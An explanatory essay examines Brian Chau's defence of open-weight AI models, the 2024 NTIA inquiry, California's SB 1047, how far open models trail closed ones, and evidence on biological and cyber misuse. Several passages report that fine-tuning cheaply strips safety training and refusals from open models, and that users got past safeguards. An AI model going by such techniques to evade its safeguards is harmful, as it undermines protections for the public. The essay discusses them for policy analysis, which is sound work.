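# Brian Chau's defense of open-weight AI models

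## Who is Brian Chau, and what was the 2024 dispute over open-weight models?

Brian Chau is a writer and former machine-learning engineer who co-founded Alliance for the Future (AFTF), an advocacy group in Washington, D.C., that opposes most regulation aimed specifically at AI. He defends open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained files so that anyone can download, run and change them. In 2024 the US government asked the public what, if anything, it should do about such models, and Chau's group took part in the inquiry.

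The dispute arose because publishing a model gives researchers, small firms and hobbyists a capable tool that they could never have built, but also gives it to criminals, with nobody watching how they use it. Chau holds that it is more dangerous for a few companies and officials to control the technology, and that the law should punish misuse where it happens.

### Chau's career and writing

Chau graduated from the University of Waterloo and has a background in pure mathematics, according to Unsupervised Learning's *Brian Chau* (2025), the notes to a podcast interview. According to The Jim Rutt Show, another podcast, he won a gold medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, and shares the record for the youngest Canadian to win one. In September 2023 he was writing software for a living and writing about American bureaucracy and political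 theory in his spare time, chiefly in his newsletter, From the New World. He also hosts a podcast of the same name, whose guests have included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

Much of Chau's writing on AI concerns what he calls "AI pluralism". In From the New World's *A Silver Bullet For Sane AI*, he describes the goal as a model "aligned with the user", so that no third party can steer the politics of a tool the user is paying for. He complains that a few far-left activists force chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to conform to their ideology.

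As a remedy, Chau wants a rule that any company releasing a fine-tuned model must release the version from before fine-tuning in a similar way. Developers build these models in two stages. The model acquires its abilities in the first, which is long and very expensive. The second, fine-tuning, is a shorter round of training on examples that people have picked or written. It changes the model's style, its specialty and, in Chau's view, its ideology. He puts the cost of the first stage at hundreds of millions of dollars or more for OpenAI's GPT-4, and the second at hundreds of dollars. The lower figure fits a small job on somebody else's finished model; large laboratories spend far more on tuning their own. Still, adjusting a model costs very little compared with building one from scratch.

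That would be a legal mandate on AI companies, which fits poorly with his advocacy group's support for deregulation. It also would not require open weights, because OpenAI could comply by offering the untuned GPT-4 through its own paid service. Chau concedes that lawyers would struggle to define the "first stage", that companies might pass off their current products as first-stage models, and that activists might turn their attention to the data used in the earlier training.

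Chau made a broader case for spreading the technology in a 2023 interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 200*. He argued that language models give everyone the once-scarce ability to write in a polished house style. He thinks this threatens newspapers such as *The New York Times*, whose advantage he believes lies more in their style than in their facts. He denied that AI makes falsehoods easier to spread, since anyone could already send a false claim to millions of people on social media. Rutt objected that one person could now fill a fake newspaper with well-written fabrications, which wasn't possible before. Chau replied that if such fabrications won people over, this would suggest that readers believe the *Times* because of its house style, whether or not its claims are true. This leaves much of Rutt's objection unanswered, because if readers do judge by style, language models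 help fabricators as well as honest outsiders.

### Alliance for the Future

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". In a February 2025 interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 283*), Chau recalled that people he knew feared the order would hurt them directly and damage open source. By his account, they agreed that somebody had to respond, but each said they were too busy. Chau volunteered, moved to Washington and co-founded AFTF.

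He described the order as a way to create a regulator that Congress had not voted for. He said the administration meant to work through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, where officials would test companies' models and then press the companies not to release some of them. He also blamed the order for encouraging political censorship in commercial chatbots. President Donald Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

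Alliance for the Future's founding manifesto describes the group as a coalition of "entrepreneurs, technologists, and policy experts" opposed to an "escalating panic" around AI. The group is a 501(c)(4), a US nonprofit that may lobby without the tight limits that apply to charities. Its chairman is Perry Metzger, a computer scientist who runs an AI startup. The group's *About Us* page lists two other board members. Jon Askonas teaches politics at the Catholic University of America and is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. Guillaume Verdon heads Extropic, which makes AI hardware, and is a founder of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants faster technological progress and resists AI regulation.

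Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged the group to be closely tied to that movement, citing Verdon's seat as its evidence. Its article, *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau has history of racist, sexist remarks*, appeared during AFTF's campaign against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill to regulate AI. Transformer also found false claims in the group's appeal to supporters, including that the bill would create an unaccountable state division with "police powers". Most of the article concerned Chau's own posts, including his repeated description of the United States as a "Black Supremacist country" and his remarks about single women. Chau did not respond to the publication's request for comment.

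Chau was still AFTF's executive director in late January 2025, when the Unsupervised Learning interview came out. AFTF now lists him among its alumni as a former executive director. He probably left the post in the first half of 2025, because the author's note to *Mr. DeepSeek Goes to Washington*, an article he published in *Arena* magazine that June, describes him as the founder of an AI startup in stealth mode and doesn't mention AFTF. The article is about what its subtitle calls the "coastal information bubbles of American AI".

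### What an open-weight release gives away

In practice, a trained language model is a large file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts billions of these numbers until the model's output comes close to what the developer wants. Anyone who has the file and a powerful enough machine can run the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the model's weights on servers it controls. Users send their requests to those servers, so the company can log or refuse requests, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up those powers by posting the weights online.

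Strictly speaking, an AI model is open source only if its developer publishes the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for an outsider to study and rebuild the model. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model drew wide attention in January 2025, published R1's weights but not its training data, so R1 is open-weight but not strictly open source. Chau, like much of the industry, often uses "open source" for both.

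Someone who holds the weights can run the model in private, with no account and no connection to the developer. They can examine its inner workings, build it into a product and share copies. They can also fine-tune it without asking anyone. According to Chau's 2025 conversation on The Jim Rutt Show, the American company Perplexity fine-tuned R1 to answer questions about Tiananmen Square and Xi Jinping. Chau's pluralism depends on this freedom to modify models. But fine-tuning works on any subject, so it can also remove a model's refusal to help write malicious software. Some closed services offer fine-tuning too, but the company can inspect the training examples and turn the customer away.

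A developer cannot take back an open-weight release, because deleting the original file does not affect the copies other people have made. If a researcher discovers a dangerous ability a month later, the developer can publish a safer version, but people who have the old one can keep using it. A company that keeps its weights closed can still publish them later. This difference is a good reason to be careful before a release and to doubt any policy that would begin afterward.

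A release can be permanent without being harmful. Researchers and officials judge the harm of an open release by its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible. Suppose a burglar borrows a book on picking locks from a public library. If a nearby shop sells the same book and free videos teach the same tricks, the burglar would have learned them anyway, and the library has added almost nothing to the town's burglaries. If the book explains how to open a lock that no other source covers, the library has added a good deal. The break-in is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to settle whether the library should have bought the book.

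The comparison is harder with AI because what is available elsewhere keeps changing. A model that adds a serious risk when it is released may add very little a year later, once others have caught up. Officials can also infer little about the next generation of models from a finding that one generation is harmless.

### The executive order and the request for comment

Biden's order told the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public about the risks and benefits of "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights, and to send the president a report with policy recommendations. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the Commerce Department, was to do this work in consultation with the Secretary of State. The order called for a study but placed no restrictions on open weights. Chau was alarmed by what the study, and the model testing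 described elsewhere in the order, might lead to.

A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. NTIA's notice in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, repeats the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Such a model learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data without human labels), contains "at least tens of billions of parameters", and applies across a wide range of contexts. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, for most purposes the same as its weights. A dual-use model also exhibits, "or could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

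The words about modification matter a great deal for open weights because a model that refuses dangerous requests at release could still meet the definition if cheap fine-tuning would make it comply.

The order contained a separate numerical test, which people often confuse with this definition. To decide which developers had to report to the government about their most powerful models, it used a cutoff of 10^26 operations, the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model. The Secretary of Commerce could change the figure. The two tests measure different things, as a rough calculation shows. A common rule of thumb puts the number of training operations at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the model trains. A model with 70 billion parameters and two trillion tokens of training text would therefore need

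6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations,

which is less than a hundredth of the cutoff. That model is easily large enough for the dual-use definition, and whether it qualifies depends on what it can do. Under the reporting cutoff its abilities would not matter, because it falls so far below the line.

NTIA published its request for comment on February 26, 2024, and gave the public until March 27 to respond. The agency wrote that open models could help small businesses and universities, encourage competition, let outside experts scrutinize the technology, and give people tools to resist authoritarian regimes. It also warned that the lack of monitoring could make it easier to produce fake intimate images of real people or run mass disinformation campaigns, and that fine-tuning requires less and less computing power.

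The request had nine numbered questions, most with several parts. NTIA first asked what "open" and "widely available" should mean, since neither term had an agreed definition. It asked whether "widely available" could be defined by the number of recipients, such as 10,000 or one million entities. It also asked how long open models take to match closed ones. If they catch up within months, keeping one set of weights closed would delay open access to similar capabilities by only that long.

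NTIA asked how the dangers of open weights compare with those of closed models and of "other types of software systems and information resources". This is the marginal-risk comparison, although the notice does not use the term. The agency also asked about the benefits of open weights, the effect of releasing training data or code alongside them, licenses, and the lessons of open-source software. It asked whether anyone knew a way to regain control of weights already in circulation, how reliable it was and what it cost.

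The questions that mattered most to a group like AFTF were about the government's role. NTIA asked how the government should be involved in "supporting or restricting" the availability of weights, whether some people or organizations should be denied access to them, and whether hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub should carry models that fail certain safety standards. It also asked whether the 10^26 cutoff would remain useful long term, and whether NTIA should look beyond models that met the dual-use definition.

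On April 5, nine days after the deadline, NTIA (2024) announced that it had received 332 written comments, which would inform its report to the president.

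## Why does Chau think open weights guard against concentrated power?

Chau's worst case for AI is an economy that depends on the technology while about three people control it. In a 2025 interview on The Jim Rutt Show, *Brian Chau on the Trump Administration and AI*, he compared this to Saudi Arabia, where everyone relies on one resource and very few people own it. He fears that regulators and established companies will restrict AI to a few hands. He doesn't think it is a natural monopoly, an industry that ends up with one firm even without interference. He thinks open weights work against concentrated control because they let newcomers compete without anyone's permission, spread the cost of training, let users change a model's politics and help rivals catch up.

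### Rules that keep competitors out

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators serve an industry at the public's expense. In its manifesto, Alliance for the Future uses the term for new agencies, organizations and licensing schemes that lock out competitors. Licensing would be especially hard to apply to open weights, since a regulator cannot license thousands of strangers who download and modify them.

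A rule can favor large companies even if it treats everyone alike. If a state required every AI developer to spend $2 million a year on safety audits and compliance staff, a startup with an annual budget of $10 million would spend 20% of it on compliance, while a company that spends $5 billion a year on AI would spend 0.04%. The large company might even welcome the rule if it drove the startup out of business. A developer that gives its weights away also has no paying users to whom it can pass on the cost.

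The example works only because the cost is fixed. If the state exempted small developers, the startup would pay nothing.

California's legislature included such an exemption in SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Chau's group campaigned against. The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Someone who fine-tuned another company's model took on the developer's duties only after spending $10 million on the fine-tuning. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, presented the $10 million threshold as a response to open-source developers' concerns, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank.

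In the *Reason* magazine article *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, Chau warned of unintended consequences for the whole country. He also signed an open letter, *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, as AFTF's executive director.

The best argument on his side was that the bill would hurt small developers indirectly. Most of them build on models trained by much richer companies, so they lose if those companies stop publishing weights. Brooks (2024), in *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, made this case as head of public policy at Stability AI, a company known for its open image model. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, objected to the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. According to the Carnegie Endowment, she argued that few people would build on a model that could stop working.

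Wiener's amendments addressed part of this by limiting key duties to models "controlled by the developer", which excludes downloaded copies. The amendments also removed a planned oversight division and the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster. But the state could still sue after one, and a company that cannot recall its weights has more reason to fear such a lawsuit than one that can switch its model off. The bill might therefore still have discouraged open releases.

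Meta, Microsoft and Google all opposed SB 1047 in long letters to lawmakers, as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) recounts, which suggests they didn't think the bill would protect them. Meta's opposition does fit the worry about open releases, because it was publishing the weights of its Llama models at the time. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In 2025 the legislature took up a milder bill that mainly required companies to report on safety, and AI companies opposed that too, according to Albergotti's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (2025).

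Chau's version of events has some support from Marc Andreessen, whose account he repeated in the 2025 interview. Andreessen described a meeting at which officials said they would pick a few AI companies and regulate startups out of existence. But Chau was relaying this secondhand, Andreessen invests in startups, and Chau added that not everyone he knew had heard the same thing.

Research on lobbying suggests a different danger, that AI companies will secure weak regulation or none at all. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, and most of them feared this outcome. The paper also counts weak rules as capture if industry influence produced them and the public suffers. Only three experts discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them said regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training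 run costs a billion dollars. One expert did describe something close to Chau's fear, saying a large company might want its existing practices written into law so that competitors have to pay to match them. Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured US AI policy.

Seventeen interviews cannot show how often capture happens, and the researchers contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. But they identified a kind of capture that Chau leaves out. One interviewee said that companies had tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act by stretching its exemption for open-source models. Chau's group could be suspected of something similar, since it offers in its manifesto to "set terms that are beneficial to the AI industry at large". Those terms might also benefit the public, but companies that lobby for licensing can also claim that licensing benefits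 the public.

### One training run for many users

Chau's group also argues that open weights prevent waste. Its manifesto puts the hardware cost of training Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, at tens of millions of dollars. Once somebody has paid for the training, others can adapt the model to their own purposes.

Suppose that 100 companies each want a specialized model, and that training one from scratch costs $50 million while fine-tuning an existing one costs $100,000. If each company trains its own, they spend $5 billion in total. If one company trains a model and publishes its weights, and the 100 fine-tune it, the total is $60 million.

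This comparison exaggerates how much open weights would save, because a closed developer also trains a model once and serves many customers. Most of the 100 companies would pay for access to somebody else's model rather than train their own. Open weights would still let them choose who runs the model and change it as they liked, and competition between hosts can lower the price. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model trails the closed leader by three points on a general index of ability and costs 60% as much.

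Someone still has to pay the $50 million. The group's manifesto recommends funding open-source organizations and encouraging AI companies to publish their models. In the 2025 interview, Chau said that Meta and the French company Mistral were betting that models would become a cheap commodity and that the money would come from products built on them. He acknowledged the worry that this could leave too little investment in basic research, but he thought the industry had not reached that point. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) likewise treats the long-term future of open models as more a question of economics than of ability.

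Openness therefore depends on a few rich developers finding it worthwhile to release their weights. Amazon makes Ergo, the leading American open-weight model as of December 2026. Companies can also change their minds. Mozilla noted in September 2026 that a major US laboratory had recently "returned" to open weights, which implies that it had previously stopped releasing them.

When a company stops publishing model weights, its earlier releases become outdated. Outsiders would struggle to build successors because they lack the money and usually don't know exactly how the originals were trained. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that a strict definition of open source requires. There are exceptions, such as a Swiss public consortium that trained a model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and code.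 To keep pace with the leading laboratories this way, a government would have to pay for much larger training runs.

Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, which isn't about Chau, argues that professional bodies, insurers and buyers can limit how people use AI, but that a handful of laboratories still make the most powerful models. Open weights have the same limitation, because they spread the power to use and modify a model much more widely than the power to make one.

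### Models with different politics

Chau's main example of a model whose politics users cannot change is Google's Gemini. In February 2024, Gemini's image generator produced racially diverse pictures of Nazi soldiers and America's founding fathers. Chau blames the Biden administration as well as Google. He says there is a "direct link" between the 2023 executive order and Gemini's bias, and he cites a sentence from Google's technical report on the model as evidence.

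Chau has used that sentence in two ways. In the Alliance for the Future manifesto, the quoted sentence is about "external groups" that Google selected for their expertise in areas including those covered by the executive order, a set of White House commitments and the Bletchley Declaration, a statement from a 2023 summit on AI safety. In *Doomsday Isn’t Coming, But Politicization Might Be*, a later essay in From the New World, he leaves out the sentence's subject and applies the rest to "the team tasked with Gemini's indoctrination".

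That changes the meaning. An external group is not Google's own team, and companies usually bring in such groups to test a model rather than train it. The sentence also explains only how Google picked its experts. Nothing in it suggests that anyone told Google to make its pictures more diverse.

Google announced the first Gemini models only five weeks after Biden signed the order, which further weakens the link between them. The White House commitments, which Google agreed to in July 2023, are a more likely influence because they encouraged research on avoiding harmful bias. Government pressure may have played a part, but Google's employees may have needed no encouragement. The manifesto itself quotes an unnamed person close to Gemini's safety work who said that roughly half of the engineering hours went into diversity.

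Chau's case for open weights holds even if the government isn't responsible for a closed model's political bias, because users are just as stuck with bias that a company builds in on its own. His case also applies to bias from the right. He suspects that if a Republican administration required models to reflect a nationalist worldview, the results would be as extreme as Gemini's.

A user who dislikes the politics of an open-weight model can pick a version that someone else has tuned. In the interview, Chau mentioned Nous Research, a group that had published an uncensored version of Llama. Officials worry that people will use fine-tuning to remove protections against discriminatory output. Whether someone sees this as a danger or a remedy depends largely on whether they think the developer's protections were fair.

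Most people will never fine-tune a model, so the freedom to modify models can produce only limited pluralism by itself. The manifesto quotes Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, who said that AI has to be diverse for the same reason the press does. Few newspaper readers start a newspaper, but they benefit if other people can. Several closed models with different politics would also give users a choice, but open weights make it cheaper to add another, because someone can fine-tune an existing model instead of training a new one.

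### How quickly competitors catch up

By 2025, Chau thought that people who expected AI to become a monopoly were relying too heavily on the example of social media. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, so new ones struggle to attract users. Rutt brought up Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that a network's value grows with the square of its membership, so a network with ten times the members is 100 times as valuable. Rutt thought an exponent of 1.5 was more realistic, which would still make the larger network about 32 times as valuable.

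Chau argued that AI works almost the opposite way, partly because of distillation, which means training one model on another model's outputs. A trailing company can ask the leading model many questions and train its own model on the answers. This gives it well-targeted training data without the leader's research costs, and the data improve whenever the leader's model does. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of doing this with ChatGPT, though Chau noted that nobody had produced conclusive evidence.

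Distillation requires only a model's answers, so it works on closed models too. It is therefore a reason to doubt that one company will dominate AI, but not in itself a reason to publish weights. Open weights do make distillation easier, because users don't need an account that the developer could block if they asked suspiciously many questions.

Results since then support Chau's main prediction. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* compares older models, scoring the best result of each period as 100. Llama 2 scored 39.9, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. In December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 came within two points of GPT-4o.

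Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models trail closed ones. For each open model, he looked for the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

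These figures put open models further behind than discussion in early 2025 suggested. In the interview with Rutt, DeepSeek was described as at most a month or two behind, but Raschka puts its R1 model 130 days behind at release. The gap also depends on the test. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in hacking and computer security. *How far behind are open models?* compared models across 17 benchmarks and found open ones 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the 8-to-10-month estimate is probably more accurate.

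Even a steady lag can hide a large difference in ability. Mozilla estimated that open models are 4.4 months behind in the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the work would take a person. For closed models, that length doubles every 5.5 months. The leading closed model can therefore handle tasks that are

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long, or about 12 hours where an open model manages seven. If closed models began doubling every three months and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would rise to about 2.8. In Mozilla's data, however, open models have been improving faster than closed ones, with a doubling time of 3.9 months.

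These comparisons cover only models that the public can use. Raschka points out that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. This is a serious problem for Chau's argument, because nobody can distill a model they cannot query. A laboratory that kept its best model private and used it for research could pull far ahead of its imitators before they knew about it.

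Catching up also takes a lot of computing power. Much of the excitement about DeepSeek came from the reported $5.6 million cost of training V3, but that figure left out the company's earlier research and experiments. Even running a finished model can be expensive. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so at one byte each its weights need 1.1 terabytes of memory, while a top graphics card for a home computer has about 32 gigabytes. Most people who want to use such a model will have to rent time on someone else's machines. They can choose between hosts, which is safer than relying on a single developer, but the owners of large data centers keep a good deal of power. Chau was hopeful about efforts to train models on computers in many places, though he said slow data transfer made this difficult.

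### The 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly it could cut people off from a closed model. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the government cited national security and that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. To make sure it complied, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer.

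The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review, Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Access began to return the next day, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

This case supports Chau's fear of central control better than the Gemini affair does. After one letter to one company, all of a tool's users lost access to it, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. The letter came from the Trump administration, which Chau had expected to reduce government control of AI.

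Anyone running an open-weight model on their own machine could have kept working, but with a weaker model, about four months behind the best closed ones if Epoch AI's average held that June. That would be a good substitute for many businesses, but not for a researcher who needed the strongest system available. Open weights also protect people only after a developer has published them, and a government can forbid the release beforehand. Once a model is published, dangerous foreign users can keep using it, as can harmless ones.

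## How does Chau answer the argument from misuse?

Chau wants the law to deal with people after they misuse AI. In 2024, several groups told NTIA that this would be too late for the most capable open models.

### The case for restriction

In its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, wanted the government to forecast when highly capable AI would arrive and to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, a comment from the defense think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Withers (2024) explained the reasoning more fully by comparing what developers of closed and open models can do about a malicious user.

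Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer watch that person, cut off access or recall the model. It can train the model before release to refuse harmful requests, but this training mostly leaves the underlying abilities in place, and people with the weights can reverse it cheaply. In the *Public Safety* chapter of its July 2024 report, NTIA cited researchers who undid the safety training of one Llama 2 model for less than $200.

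Further training can also add abilities. Withers thought one reason AI was not yet good at sophisticated hacking was that the best examples of such hacking are not public. A hostile government has examples of its own and could train an open model on them.

Withers also saw a limit to the comparison with open-source software. Publishing a program's code can make its users safer, because strangers find and fix the bugs. With a powerful AI model, much of the danger comes from what the user might do with it, and having more people inspect the weights won't change that.

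These points explain why a mistake would be permanent, but not how likely it is. Chau disputes both the danger and the remedy.

### Punishing the act

In its manifesto, Alliance for the Future claims that society has always handled the harmful uses of a technology by "banning the negative action, not the technology itself". If someone writes a hacking program in C++, the courts punish that person and leave other C++ programmers alone. If someone runs a scam by email, nobody prosecutes the inventors of email.

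This is a good approach to most of the harms the manifesto lists. Fraud is common, so the police learn how to investigate it. A court can order the fraudster to repay the money, and the threat of prison deters some others.

Academic work gave Chau some support. In a comment to NTIA (Stanford HAI, 2024), 21 researchers reviewed the evidence on seven kinds of misuse. They found a study convincingly showing that open models added to the danger for only one kind, child sexual abuse material. In their own preliminary assessment, they also found a considerable added risk from fake intimate images of real people. Even for these harms, they thought the best place to intervene might be "downstream of model weights".

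The email comparison is weaker than it looks, because email companies filter out scams and close scammers' accounts without waiting for a conviction. A developer can do the same with a closed model but not with an open one.

Punishment also works badly against rare catastrophes. Suppose an attack that would kill 100,000 people has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in any year. That averages 100 deaths a year, but in nearly every year nobody would die, so the police and courts would have no cases to learn from until the attack had happened. The attacker could never compensate the victims and might not fear prison.

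Governments restrict the tools for dangers of this kind. The United States licenses explosives dealers and registers laboratories that keep certain dangerous germs. The manifesto's "always" is therefore historically wrong. Chau could fairly answer that these controls are narrow, and that a general-purpose AI model is more like electricity than dynamite.

### What "dual-use" covers

Chau also objects to the term "dual-use". According to the manifesto, the transmitter in a phone is little different from the one in a remote-controlled bomb, and cars, planes and ships all have military uses. In his From the New World essay on the NTIA report, Chau concludes that the category "obscures more than it defines". He adds that he sees no scientific basis for the order's size threshold of tens of billions of parameters.

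Chau is right to doubt the threshold. NTIA itself thought officials should consider any sufficiently capable biological design tool, a kind of specialized scientific software, regardless of its size.

The transmitter example proves less because phone transmitters have almost no marginal risk. Restricting them would be pointless, since a bomber could easily find a substitute, and millions of other people would lose their phones. The same reasoning wouldn't apply to a model that could do something dangerous that no other available tool could do. The order's definition also required dangerous abilities, not just a possible military use.

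Officials can test each model for such abilities. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), some models might enable severe misuse if developers released their weights, while others might concentrate a great deal of power if developers kept them closed. A single rule for all open models would be wrong for one of these groups.

### Making a weapon and knowing how

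Chau's best argument is about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He praised NTIA for recognizing that the hard part is often making the weapon, which takes materials, equipment and practical skill. The agency found that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with such weapons than they could find on the internet. It warned that this might change with models that reasoned better over many steps or were trained on confidential data.

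A simple calculation shows how the argument works. Suppose an attacker has to learn what to do, make the weapon, and use it without getting caught. If the chances of managing these are 50%, 1% and 20%, the chance of managing all three is

0.5 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.001,

or one in 1,000. An AI model that made the knowledge certain would double this to one in 500, and could do no more, because a probability can't exceed 100%. But if the model also raised the chance of making the weapon from 1% to 5%, the result would be

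1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01,

or one in 100, ten times the original figure.

The argument therefore assumes that AI gives little help with production and that attackers already have a fair chance of finding the knowledge without AI. If that chance were only 5%, AI that raised it to 100% would multiply the total by 20.

In his essay, Chau also asks whether, for some weapons, changing the supply chain would be better than heavily restricting information. Guarding materials and equipment would work against attackers regardless of how they had learned what to do. It would also go beyond punishing the harmful act, because the control would apply before any crime.

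Two studies from February 2026 bear on these assumptions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Participants worked entirely on a computer and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. People with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the experts had no AI and at most 30 minutes for each question. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

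In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks, without guidance, on tasks that stood in for the stages of producing a virus. Half had only the internet, while the other half could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

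So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The laboratory trial supports Chau's claim about production, at least for novices. In the computer-based study, AI helped people far more than the internet did, which is evidence against applying NTIA's finding to newer models.

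Both studies used closed models from 2025. Open models have tended to catch up within months, so by December 2026 people could download models that did at least as well on general tests. AI may also be getting more useful for production. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory procedures and working out why an experiment failed. But giving good advice about an experiment is still easier than carrying it out.

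OpenAI directly studied the danger from an open model before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an expert attacker who could spend at least $1 million on computing. In biology, the retrained model did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model on most of the company's own tests and about as well on outside tests. It did slightly better than other open models on some tests.

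The researchers concluded that the release would add little risk. They had not retrained the rival open models in the same way, so the comparison probably exaggerated how far gpt-oss was ahead. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and agreed that the model fell short of "High" capability, the level at which it would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

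Wallace and colleagues also warned against judging each release only by what it adds to the last. If ten releases in a row each made open models 10% more capable of harm, no single release would stand out, but together they would make the models 2.6 times as capable. By July 2025, OpenAI was already treating one closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" capability in biology. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) infers that open models could soon cross such thresholds too.

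Chau can point out that the predicted disasters have not happened. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but rejects this as evidence of safety. That goes a little too far, because years of use without a catastrophe are some evidence that the older models are safe, though very little evidence about a model released last month.

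### Hacking with open models

The argument about production doesn't apply to hacking, because a hacker has nothing physical to make. A model that can find a flaw in a program may also be able to write the attack and carry it out.

In 2024 NTIA called the added risk of cyberattacks from open models uncertain. It expected the largest near-term effect to be on phishing and similar tricks, and warned that more attacks could overwhelm law enforcement. A year later, OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss still performed poorly at hacking. Without hints, both it and o3 failed every attack on a simulated network.

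Open models have improved a great deal since then. UK AISI estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that the best ones trailed closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

That same month the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The main test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. In a separate test of 41 tasks on software used in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the leading closed models achieved in 20 tasks on average.

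The simulated network had no defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a route through it. The result therefore suggests more danger to small, poorly protected organizations than to banks. Still, an attacker can try more than once. At a 10% success rate, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success about 65% of the time, although failed attempts on a real network might set off alarms.

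Defenders can use open models too. Moonshot argues that open models help more organizations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). In 2024, researchers at Stanford HAI judged the added risk from automated flaw-finding to be low, partly because AI also helps defenders.

UK AISI sees a benefit in the months it takes open models to catch up with closed ones, because people who defend computer systems can use the best closed models to fix flaws before open models can exploit them. This is awkward for Chau, since defenders get that time only if developers keep the strongest models closed at first.

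### Safeguards and lay users

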